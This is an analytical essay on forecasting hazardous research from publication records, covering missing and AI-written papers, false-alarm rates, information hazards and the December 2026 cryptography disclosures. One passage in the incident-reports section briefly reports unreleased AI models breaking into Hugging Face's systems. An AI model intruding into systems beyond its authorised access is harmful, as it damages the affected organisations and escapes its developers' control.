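Other papers are missing because of their language. The Map of Science does not cover papers published only in China-based journals, and the audit excluded papers that weren't in English. Ioannidis and colleagues found that Chinese AI start-ups consistently published more than American ones, so a collection of English papers could miss work from companies that publish relatively openly.

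Some advances never become papers. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, argues that whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its work matters more than whether it publishes in journals or on blogs. By that standard, a company could be fairly transparent without publishing any papers, but a bibliometric search would not detect its work.

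Publication records can miss a result even when nobody is keeping it secret. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how an Anthropic mathematician used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding open problem. The mathematician announced it on social media, without a preprint, and the post had more than 39 million views within about a week. Almost anyone following mathematics could have heard about the result before it appeared in a database of papers.

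### Papers written with AI

Publication records also contain a growing number of papers written with AI, which make other signals harder to interpret. In September 2026, arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions. In October, it limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked 168,553 authors on three preprint servers from January 2022 to July 2024. Authors who used language models posted more papers. The increase was 43% on arXiv and 71% on bioRxiv for authors with East Asian names, and 26% and 42% for those with Caucasian names. These estimates may be too high because they depend on when an author's abstracts first look machine-assisted, which is more likely to happen in a month when the author posts several papers.

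Even a modest increase in papers per researcher can look like growth in a field. If researchers on a topic write 43% more papers after three years without doing anything new, the topic appears to grow by almost 13% a year. That would pass Klavans and colleagues' threshold for exceptional growth if the rest of the literature grew at its usual rate. These increases differ between fields, so they don't cancel out.

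Removing machine-generated papers is difficult. In October 2025, arXiv restricted review and position papers in computer science. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) found that a larger share of reviews than of ordinary research articles were machine-generated, but that the research articles included far more machine-generated papers in total. Good prose is no longer a reliable sign of quality either. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* found that complex writing was associated with higher quality in papers written without AI, but with lower quality in papers written with it.

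Citations might not help much in distinguishing AI-assisted papers from others. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found no consistent citation disadvantage for AI-assisted papers when it compared papers over equal periods after publication. This is also a reason not to dismiss all such papers as noise, since many researchers use AI to write up good work.

Papers whose ideas come from AI may be less useful for forecasting. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with later human papers that built on the same earlier work. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's frontier keywords, compared with 36.5% for the human papers. If many papers come to resemble those ideas, the literature will contain less information about where research is heading.

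### What other records can add

Analysts can look beyond papers, but little evidence shows how much this improves warnings. Research grants are one of the few other sources that anyone has compared with a forecast. In Gracia's comparison, the topics with the most grants did no better than random ones.

Patents are another source of evidence. ETO reports how many patents cite the papers in each cluster, which can show that inventors are using the research. This helps less with unpublished work, because the count includes only patents that cite published papers. Patents are also probably more informative about drugs than about language models. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little from disclosing technical advances, according to Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas.

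Job advertisements and computing purchases could show what a company is planning, but not how good the results will be. For example, a large order of chips shows that a company is investing in AI, but not what the resulting model can do. The tests of growth forecasts described earlier relied mainly on papers, so they don't show what hiring and purchasing records would have added.

Code repositories can be more informative than publication records, particularly when a company releases its model weights, because outsiders can then test the model directly. Zhou and Freeman did this with GLM-5.2 in their replication study. It wouldn't work for a model whose weights are never released.

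Incident reports sometimes reveal what unreleased AI models can do. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face to such models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which uses news reports to trace connections between AI companies, found 35 documents about what appears to be the same incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026. The public learned something about unreleased models without a research paper, but only after the models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

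News coverage is also uneven. The top 10% of the 2,561 publishers in that data set supplied about 81% of the reported connections, and Yahoo Finance alone supplied 21%. Incidents at less famous companies may get little attention. Companies may also keep incidents quiet. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a 2025 study that found driverless car makers were reluctant to share crash data because of competition.

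Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could fill the largest gap because they can examine models before release, but they need permission to publish their findings. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over publication until at least early October 2026, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can disclose when the cuts are large.

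## Why would most alarms be false, and what would they cost?

Even if publication records were complete and up to date, most alarms about dangerous research would probably be false, because dangerous cases are rare among harmless ones. Axelsson (1999) describes the same problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Among a million people, the test detects 99 of the 100 who are sick but also gives a positive result to about 10,000 healthy people.

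### Fifty worrying clusters among 91,000

A detector that searched the Map of Science would face similar odds. ETO currently sorts the world's research into just over 91,000 clusters. Suppose that 50 of them are worrying, an invented number because nobody knows the real one. Suppose the detector has a recall of 71% and a specificity of 73%, which *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) reported for Britain's health early-warning system. These figures are probably generous, since a new drug is easier to assess than a field of research.

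| | Worrying | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 24,557 | 24,593 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 66,393 | 66,407 |
| Total | 50 | 90,950 | 91,000 |

The detector finds most of the worrying clusters, but only about one flag in 700 is right, a precision of 0.14%.

Before the search, the odds that a random cluster is worrying are 50 to 90,950, or about 1 to 1,800. A flag multiplies these odds by the recall divided by the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that the method flags). Here that is 71/27, or about 2.6, which raises the odds to roughly 1 to 700. A flagged cluster is therefore more likely to be worrying than a random one, but the increase is far too small to make up for how rare worrying clusters are.

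The precision depends on the assumptions. With 500 worrying clusters instead of 50, it would be 1.4%. With 50 clusters, it would be 0.25% at the favourable ends of Simpson and colleagues' confidence intervals for recall and specificity (92% and 80%). At the unfavourable ends (36% and 64%), the flags would be no better than random picks. In all these cases, at least 98% of the alarms would be false.

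### Pairs, threes and fours

Convergence involves combinations of clusters, and the 91,000 clusters form about 4.14 billion pairs (91,000 × 90,999 / 2). Suppose ten of these pairs are hazardous, and a much better detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only one harmless pair in 1,000. It would flag nine hazardous pairs and about 4.1 million harmless ones, so about one flag in 460,000 would be right.

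For half the flags to be right, the detector could raise only nine false alarms, a false-positive rate of about two in a billion. Axelsson imagined a computer network with two break-ins a day and calculated that its detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for most alarms to be genuine. Axelsson doubted that a system could achieve even that while still detecting most break-ins. Finding more of the dangerous pairs would hardly help, because a detector that found all ten would still raise 4.1 million false alarms.

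The false alarm problem is much worse for larger groups. The table assumes that ten groups of each size are hazardous, counting only groups in which every member is needed to create the hazard, and that the detector again finds nine of the ten.

| Clusters in the group | Number of groups | False alarms at one in 1,000 | False-positive rate needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.14 billion | 4.1 million | 2 in a billion |
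| Three | 126 trillion | 126 billion | 7 in 100 trillion |
| Four | 2.9 quintillion | 2.9 quadrillion | 3 in a quintillion |

Ride-hailing, with its four threads, would belong in the last row. There might be more hazardous combinations of three than hazardous pairs, but precision would fall unless there were about 30,000 times as many. Adding other kinds of record would also enlarge the search. Including ETO's roughly 116,000 patent clusters, for example, would raise the number of pairs to 21 billion.

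An analyst could apply several tests in a row and keep only the pairs that pass them all. If three tests were each as good as the one above and their errors were independent, they would leave about four false alarms and seven of the ten hazardous pairs. That would be an excellent result, but the errors are unlikely to be independent if all three tests use the same papers. Two popular topics with a lot of shared vocabulary could produce the same false alarm in a word count, a citation measure and a language model.

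### Scores that hide the false alarms

Overall accuracy is misleading here, as it is for growth forecasts. The pair detector classifies 99.9% of all pairs correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9999998% correctly.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can also hide how many alarms would be false. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Because recall uses only the hazardous pairs and the false-positive rate only the harmless ones, the area is the same whether there are a thousand harmless pairs for each hazardous one or 414 million. Even with an extraordinary AUC of 0.9999, a hazardous pair would on average rank below about 414,000 harmless ones.

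Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can mislead when true cases are rare, because people misinterpret specificity, and recommend plotting precision against recall instead. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the warning and reports the area under both curves for tasks such as detecting credit card fraud, where 0.17% of cases are fraudulent. The hazardous pairs in the example above are about 700,000 times rarer than those fraud cases.

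McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the precision-recall area is not generally the better score for rare cases and can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. A detector of dangerous research might therefore score well by performing well in fields with many known hazards, even if it performed poorly in others. Reviewers would probably learn more from a simpler figure, the number of false alarms they would have to read for each real one.

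### Too few cases to learn from

The numbers of worrying clusters and hazardous pairs here are invented because there are hardly any confirmed cases to count. Growth forecasters have thousands of past examples, but ETO's first growth model still had a precision of only about 10%. A program trained on ten examples of hazardous convergence could easily learn only the peculiarities of those ten, which wouldn't help it recognize new cases.

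Testing a detector would be just as difficult. If it found nine of ten known cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. The false-positive rate would be even harder to establish. To be 95% confident that it was below two in a billion, a tester would have to run the detector on about 1.5 billion harmless pairs without a false alarm. Someone would also have to check that all those pairs were harmless.

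Researchers could test a detector on harmless convergences, which are plentiful. This would show whether it can detect lines of research coming together, but not whether it can identify the few combinations that are dangerous.

### Reviewers' time and attention

At a minimum, each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. If each check took an hour, one full-time reviewer would need about 12 years for the 24,600 flagged clusters and about 2,000 years for the flagged pairs.

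Reviewers may also stop taking the alarms seriously. Axelsson believed that a security officer who kept finding false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. Similarly, staff who are used to false burglar alarms during the working day are less likely to react to a real one at that time. Axelsson had not measured this effect, and acknowledged that the probabilities in the calculation were also subjective. But if the effect is real, a detector's recall overstates how many hazards people will catch. If reviewers dismissed half of the correct flags from a detector with 90% recall, they would catch only 45% of the hazards.

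### Research on hold

Officials who prefer a long list to a short one may pause research that their own staff have judged to fall outside the rules. In 2025 a US presidential order restricted "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers certain experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked its infectious disease institute which projects might fall under the definition. Staff identified them, then cut the list to those they judged did meet it, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

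NIH had chosen recall over precision. ASM (2025), the American microbiology society, protested on behalf of 40 organisations that suspending dozens of grants was hampering work on treatments and diagnostics. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the US rules, reports 40 suspended projects. About half concern a single disease that is treatable and spreads slowly, and some involve antibody research not directly connected to a pathogen.

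The temporary pause continued after the US government issued a new policy in July 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged work on hold until the agency had rules for applying the new policy. The projects were still suspended in September, according to Huxiu. The new review board had not yet judged them, so they can't all be counted as false alarms, but any harmless ones had lost more than a year.

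The new policy also gives scientists reasons to avoid work that nobody has flagged. Institutions and lead researchers must attest that their proposals fall outside the forbidden categories, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. Huxiu reports that violators can lose their funding and access to new federal life-science grants for up to five years. Yet the boundaries of these categories are unclear. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who supports stricter controls, said the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that the policy states it does not ban the development of essential medical products. A cautious scientist might still drop a useful project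 that comes close to a forbidden category.

Earlier rules may have made research more expensive. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* describes an analysis, led by Elizabeth Casman, of a field regulated by two American security laws. Scientists in the field published an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards. The laws may not explain the whole fall, since funding might have grown faster than scientists could use it.

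### Suspicion of people and countries

A list of flagged papers also identifies their authors, institutions and countries. No one seems to have published measurements of what happens to scientists when text mining flags their work, but several studies have examined the crackdown on foreign influence in research that the United States began in 2018.

By July 2021, NIH's part of this effort had involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases concerned links with China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 US life scientists who had previously published with colleagues in China to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the first group published about 2% fewer papers than expected from the comparison, and citations to their work fell by about 10%. The pandemic makes the later years harder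 to interpret, but the decline began before it. The scientists under investigation were too few to account for such a fall, so much of it probably occurred among people NIH never investigated. Some of the 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed said they were less willing to start projects with colleagues in China.

Funding fell too. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 US scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year after the tensions began. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. Many scientists changed topic, which reduced the loss for some, but not for early-career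 scientists, those of Asian descent or those in the fields with the highest dropout rates.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 academic scientists of Chinese heritage in the United States. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that 72% did not feel safe as researchers. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China, reports that 45% avoided applying for federal grants and 61% had considered leaving the country. The most worried scientists may have been the most likely to answer, so these percentages could be too high for the whole group.

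These effects followed investigations that put people's grants or jobs at risk. A list that prompts an expert to read a few abstracts should do much less harm, as long as it stays private and has no consequences for the authors.

Pressure may also reduce collaboration in fields it wasn't aimed at. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors had fallen since 2018 by 3 to 6 percentage points in the fields closest to military uses, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as nursing and psychology. Wagner attributes much of the decline to the growth of China's own research and does not estimate the effect of any policy. The data also can't include collaborations that scientists decided not to start.

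Wagner also found that after 2018, computer science papers from China used some security-related words less often and many civilian terms much more often. The sample is preliminary, and other security-related words became more common, so researchers may have changed subjects. But if they are rewording abstracts to avoid suspicion, keyword searches will become less reliable the more people use them.

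### When an imprecise list is worth checking

A detector can be wrong almost every time and still be useful. If checking is cheap and missing a hazard would be very costly, experts can work through a ranked list and dismiss the false alarms. The rule is to flag an item for checking if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the item is hazardous, L is the loss that a check would avoid, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose a museum can inspect a picture frame for woodworm for £20, and catching an infestation early saves £50,000. An inspection is worthwhile if the chance of woodworm is greater than 1 in 2,500. A warning that is right one time in 700 easily passes, because following it saves about £71 on average.

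This argument is strong for single clusters. If each flag takes an expert an hour to check, at $100 an hour, checking all 24,600 would cost about $2.5 million, or about $70,000 for each worrying cluster found. That is very little compared with the harm people hope to prevent.

For pairs, the cost is about $414 million, or $46 million for each hazardous pair. If avoiding a catastrophe were worth $1 trillion, the rule would justify not only that cost but also skipping the detector and checking all 4.14 billion pairs, for $414 billion. But the figure of ten hazardous pairs used in this calculation is invented, and with a loss that large, almost any guess at the number would justify almost any amount of checking.

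The loss avoided is also smaller than the full loss, because a check achieves nothing if the reviewer doesn't recognise the danger or nobody can do anything about it. If reviewers recognised half of the hazards and people could then prevent one in ten of those, L would be a twentieth of the full loss.

Experts also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged 1% of the 4.1 million harmless pairs to be dangerous, more than 41,000 would face further investigation or delay. Scientists would bear much of that burden, so an agency that counted only its own spending, such as reviewers' pay, would flag too much.

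The rule also treats each item separately, as if there were always another reviewer available. A team that checked 500 randomly chosen flagged pairs a year would find a real hazard about once every 900 years. The ranking would help such a team only if it put hazardous pairs very near the top.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a similar problem in computer security, where acting on every signal is too expensive but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting. For research, this could mean responding only to clusters that a detector flags year after year. With the recall and specificity used above, and assuming that each year's result is independent, a cluster would need flags in eight consecutive years before it was more likely than not to be worrying. Only about three of the 50 worrying clusters would be flagged in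 all eight years.

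## Who should see a warning, and can the warning itself do harm?

A correct list of hazardous combinations would help people trying to prevent harm, but also anyone hoping to cause it. Suppose a botanist combines public maps of soil, rainfall and woodland with old museum records to identify the 30 places where a rare orchid is most likely to grow. Wardens could use the list to guard the plants, but so could collectors who want to dig them up. Although the maps and records were already public, nobody knew which places to visit until the botanist combined them.

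### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data, such as a blueprint, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea, because a well-prepared reader may be able to work out the details. Just learning that something is possible can also make people more likely to succeed at it.

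Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk of pointing out an especially potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the most promising ones shortens that search.

A list of dangerous combinations drawn from open papers would mainly be an attention hazard, like the orchid list. Its usefulness to an adversary would depend on its precision. If only one flagged pair in 460,000 were hazardous, as with the imaginary pair detector, an adversary would have as much trouble with the false alarms as a reviewer. But experts who checked the flags and wrote down the nine real hazards would produce a short, reliable list, so their conclusions would need much more protection than the program's raw output.

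Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that research supplying one "piece of the puzzle" is less hazardous if many other pieces are still unknown, and that the pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous. By this reasoning, a warning can name one growing area of research without revealing much, but one that lists every piece and shows which is missing is close to a plan.

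The danger also depends on who might misuse the information. A few highly skilled groups could probably make an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it would tell them little. But if the likely adversaries are numerous and unskilled, most of them might never have made even an easy discovery.

Warnings without technical detail may have backfired before. According to Lewis and colleagues, an international agreement against biological weapons showed Japan that Western powers considered them useful, and inspired its own programme. They also write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin one. Motives are hard to establish, so these cases are suggestive at best, but they are a reason to consider who will see even a vague warning. Swanson and colleagues published their 2001 list of viruses for people planning defences, but anyone could read it.

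### A search for ideas that nobody is likely to have

A program that looks for neglected combinations raises the problem directly. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built one to suggest research projects, developing Sourati and Evans's idea of "alien" hypotheses. They reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring ideas. For any three ideas, the program estimates how well they fit together and how likely existing researchers are to think of combining them. It then searches for sets that fit well but that nobody seems likely to propose.

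In a test using only papers from before 2025, the program ranked 1.14 million sets of three ideas. When it ranked them only by how well the ideas fitted together, its top 10,000 contained 762 of the 2,424 sets that appeared in 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. This precision of 7.6% is high for a search of this size.

The program did much worse with new combinations. Of the 2025 sets, 1,411 had never appeared together in an earlier paper, and the program found 29, when about 12 were expected by chance. Giving some weight to how unlikely researchers were to think of a set raised this to 40. A good idea may take more than a year to appear in print, so these counts may miss some good ideas. In a small blind comparison, specialists rated the program's ideas as highly as those of a leading language model, but random combinations scored almost as well.

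Artiles and colleagues point out that a combination may be missing from the literature because nobody has thought of it, or because researchers avoid it for ethical or safety reasons. Their program cannot tell these apart, so in a field with dual-use risks it might suggest the combinations that scientists have chosen to leave alone. They apply the method only to literatures where recombining ideas is low-risk, and say that extending it to dual-use fields requires a dedicated safety analysis. They also recommend screening the results before release.

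Restricting the literature seems more dependable than screening the results. Screening requires somebody to recognise a dangerous combination on sight, and no published method has been shown to do that reliably.

### Openness and restriction

Openness lets more people check a warning, which matters a great deal if most warnings are false. Lewis and colleagues describe a group that reported a new variety of a toxin in 2013 but withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins did not seem to work against it. This severely limited the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the organism that made the toxin, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, so secrecy had apparently prolonged a false alarm.

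Supporters of restriction can reply that the group could have had the sequence checked without publishing it, by giving it to a few trusted laboratories at the start. That would probably have solved the problem in this case, but somebody has to choose the checkers, and they may need to be very specialised. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that if an attack completely breaks a code, anyone can check it by running it. A subtler attack may come with a computer-checked proof, but a human expert often still has to judge whether it proves the right statement. Checking a claim that four research threads are dangerous together could require experts from all four fields.

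Openness also gives people time to prepare. Some experts thought an alarming paper about an animal virus was useful because it suggested that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs. The argument is strongest when defenders can act quickly. If a defence would take ten years to develop and misuse would take one, publication could leave people exposed for nine years.

Another argument against secrecy is that others will make the same discovery anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for this. But both are leading AI developers with enormous resources, so their success doesn't show that a small criminal group could do the same. Even if secrecy only delays the discovery, defenders may need that time.

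Secrecy can also benefit the people who keep the secret. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings must stay private. A company could call a result hazardous mainly to keep it from competitors. An agency could reduce this suspicion by publishing its rules and how many warnings it has issued. It could also seal each warning with a digital fingerprint, as Gracia did with growth forecasts, so that outsiders could check the warning later.

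The main argument for restricting a warning is that it can still be published later, but can't be withdrawn once it is published. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating the hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They also say that this makes information that clarifies a hazard very valuable, so an agency that restricts a warning should still want somebody to investigate the hazard.

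Restricting information late can be worse than not restricting it at all, because adversaries can learn from a public dispute over publication what experts consider most dangerous. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes a related problem, in which scientists published a laboratory method and media coverage then spelled out how people might misuse it. Critics who warn about a paper in public may reach more people than the paper did.

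### Review and tiered access

Journals usually see research after it is finished. In 2011, *Science* and *Nature* flagged two manuscripts about a virus, according to the National Academies. A US advisory board recommended against publishing them, and a moratorium on similar research followed. But one of the scientists had already presented the work at a conference, and the dispute came to involve several governments and the World Health Organization. Seven years later, Lewis and colleagues considered the arguments about publication largely unresolved. They recommend predicting, before work begins, which projects are likely to produce hazardous information.

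Funders are in a better position to do this, and after the dispute US officials introduced new checks on some proposals before funding. But Sharma and colleagues report that fewer than 25 countries have formal oversight of dual-use research of concern. They also note that scientists can avoid a strict journal by posting a preprint on a server with looser checks.

Tiered access gives different people different amounts of information. The wardens could have the exact locations of the orchids, local police the names of the villages, and everyone else a number to call if they see someone digging. Sharma and colleagues propose similar tiers for biology, with open summaries of findings and controlled access to high-risk methods. AI companies already restrict some abilities this way, including through the access programmes for biology. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead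 of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first.

People can sometimes use a list without seeing it. Esvelt proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA with one-way encryption, which scrambles information in a way that is very hard to undo. A builder could check a plot of land against the orchid list the same way. A computer would scramble the plot's map reference, compare it with the scrambled list and report whether there was a match. The builder wouldn't see the other locations, but someone who could check thousands of plots could gradually rebuild the list, so the operators would have to limit the number of checks. Research proposals would be harder to screen than map references, because two descriptions of the same idea rarely match word for word.

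### The cryptography warning of December 2026

AI companies have published some discoveries in cryptography openly and restricted others. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 did affect cryptography in use, so the companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

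*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. The public first learned of the discoveries on December 2. US agencies said the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

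This gave people something to do without explaining how to exploit the weaknesses. The replacement standards already existed and rest on different mathematics, so a network operator could act on the warning without knowing the details. Anthropic and OpenAI decided to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. They had planned to do so several years from now. A warning about a dangerous combination in biology would be much harder to act on in this way unless a suitable defence already existed.

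The partial warning also did harm. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they still advised businesses to switch quickly. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security specialist Christopher Soghoian (2026) complains that the government would not say which encryption was affected and that the experts who could explain it were staying quiet. He argues that officials should brief cryptographers and let them talk. Any capable group could also learn from the announcement that there was something to find.

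In the essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser considers responsible disclosure essential, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and repair their systems, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite the essay in their statement, also have an interest in continuing their research.

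The best reply is probably that research can help an adversary if its results leak. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

Goldwasser's argument seems stronger for cryptography than for biology. People can't replace their immune systems, but engineers can replace a weak code once they know about it, even if that takes years.

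### Acting on an uncertain warning

A test is often a good first response to a warning because it can cost much less than acting on the warning. Suppose a library hears that damp may be reaching its basement, and there is a 5% chance that this is true. Damp would ruin £100,000 worth of books. Moving them immediately would cost £10,000, while waiting would cost £5,000 on average. Suppose also that a £500 survey detects damp 90% of the time when it is there, and wrongly reports it 10% of the time when it isn't. Paying for the survey, and moving the books only if it reports damp, would cost £2,400 on average.

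Testing a hazardous combination is harder, because a test could create the hazard or produce results that need protection. AI evaluators can use closed networks and imitation targets, as they did in the replication studies. Biologists can test harmless parts separately, as in the laboratory trial of beginners, but they don't learn how well the parts work together.

Defences are easier to justify when they would be useful even if the warning were wrong. The new encryption standards also protect against future quantum computers, and preparations for a deliberate epidemic could help with a natural one. Another advantage of such broad defences is that most of the people building them don't need to know the details of the warning.

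The researchers involved may know why a combination wouldn't work, or may be willing to change their plans, as some scientists did over mirror life. But consulting them spreads the warning further and may make them fear for their funding. A reviewer could ask each group only about its own part, but then no group could judge the whole combination.

Waiting is reasonable for most flags, since most will be false alarms. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes a National Academies framework that helps analysts identify bottlenecks and barriers, then watch for advances that remove them. Someone who received a warning could also do this, by noting which part was still missing and reconsidering when it appeared. That would work only if they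 heard about the advance, which a company might keep private.
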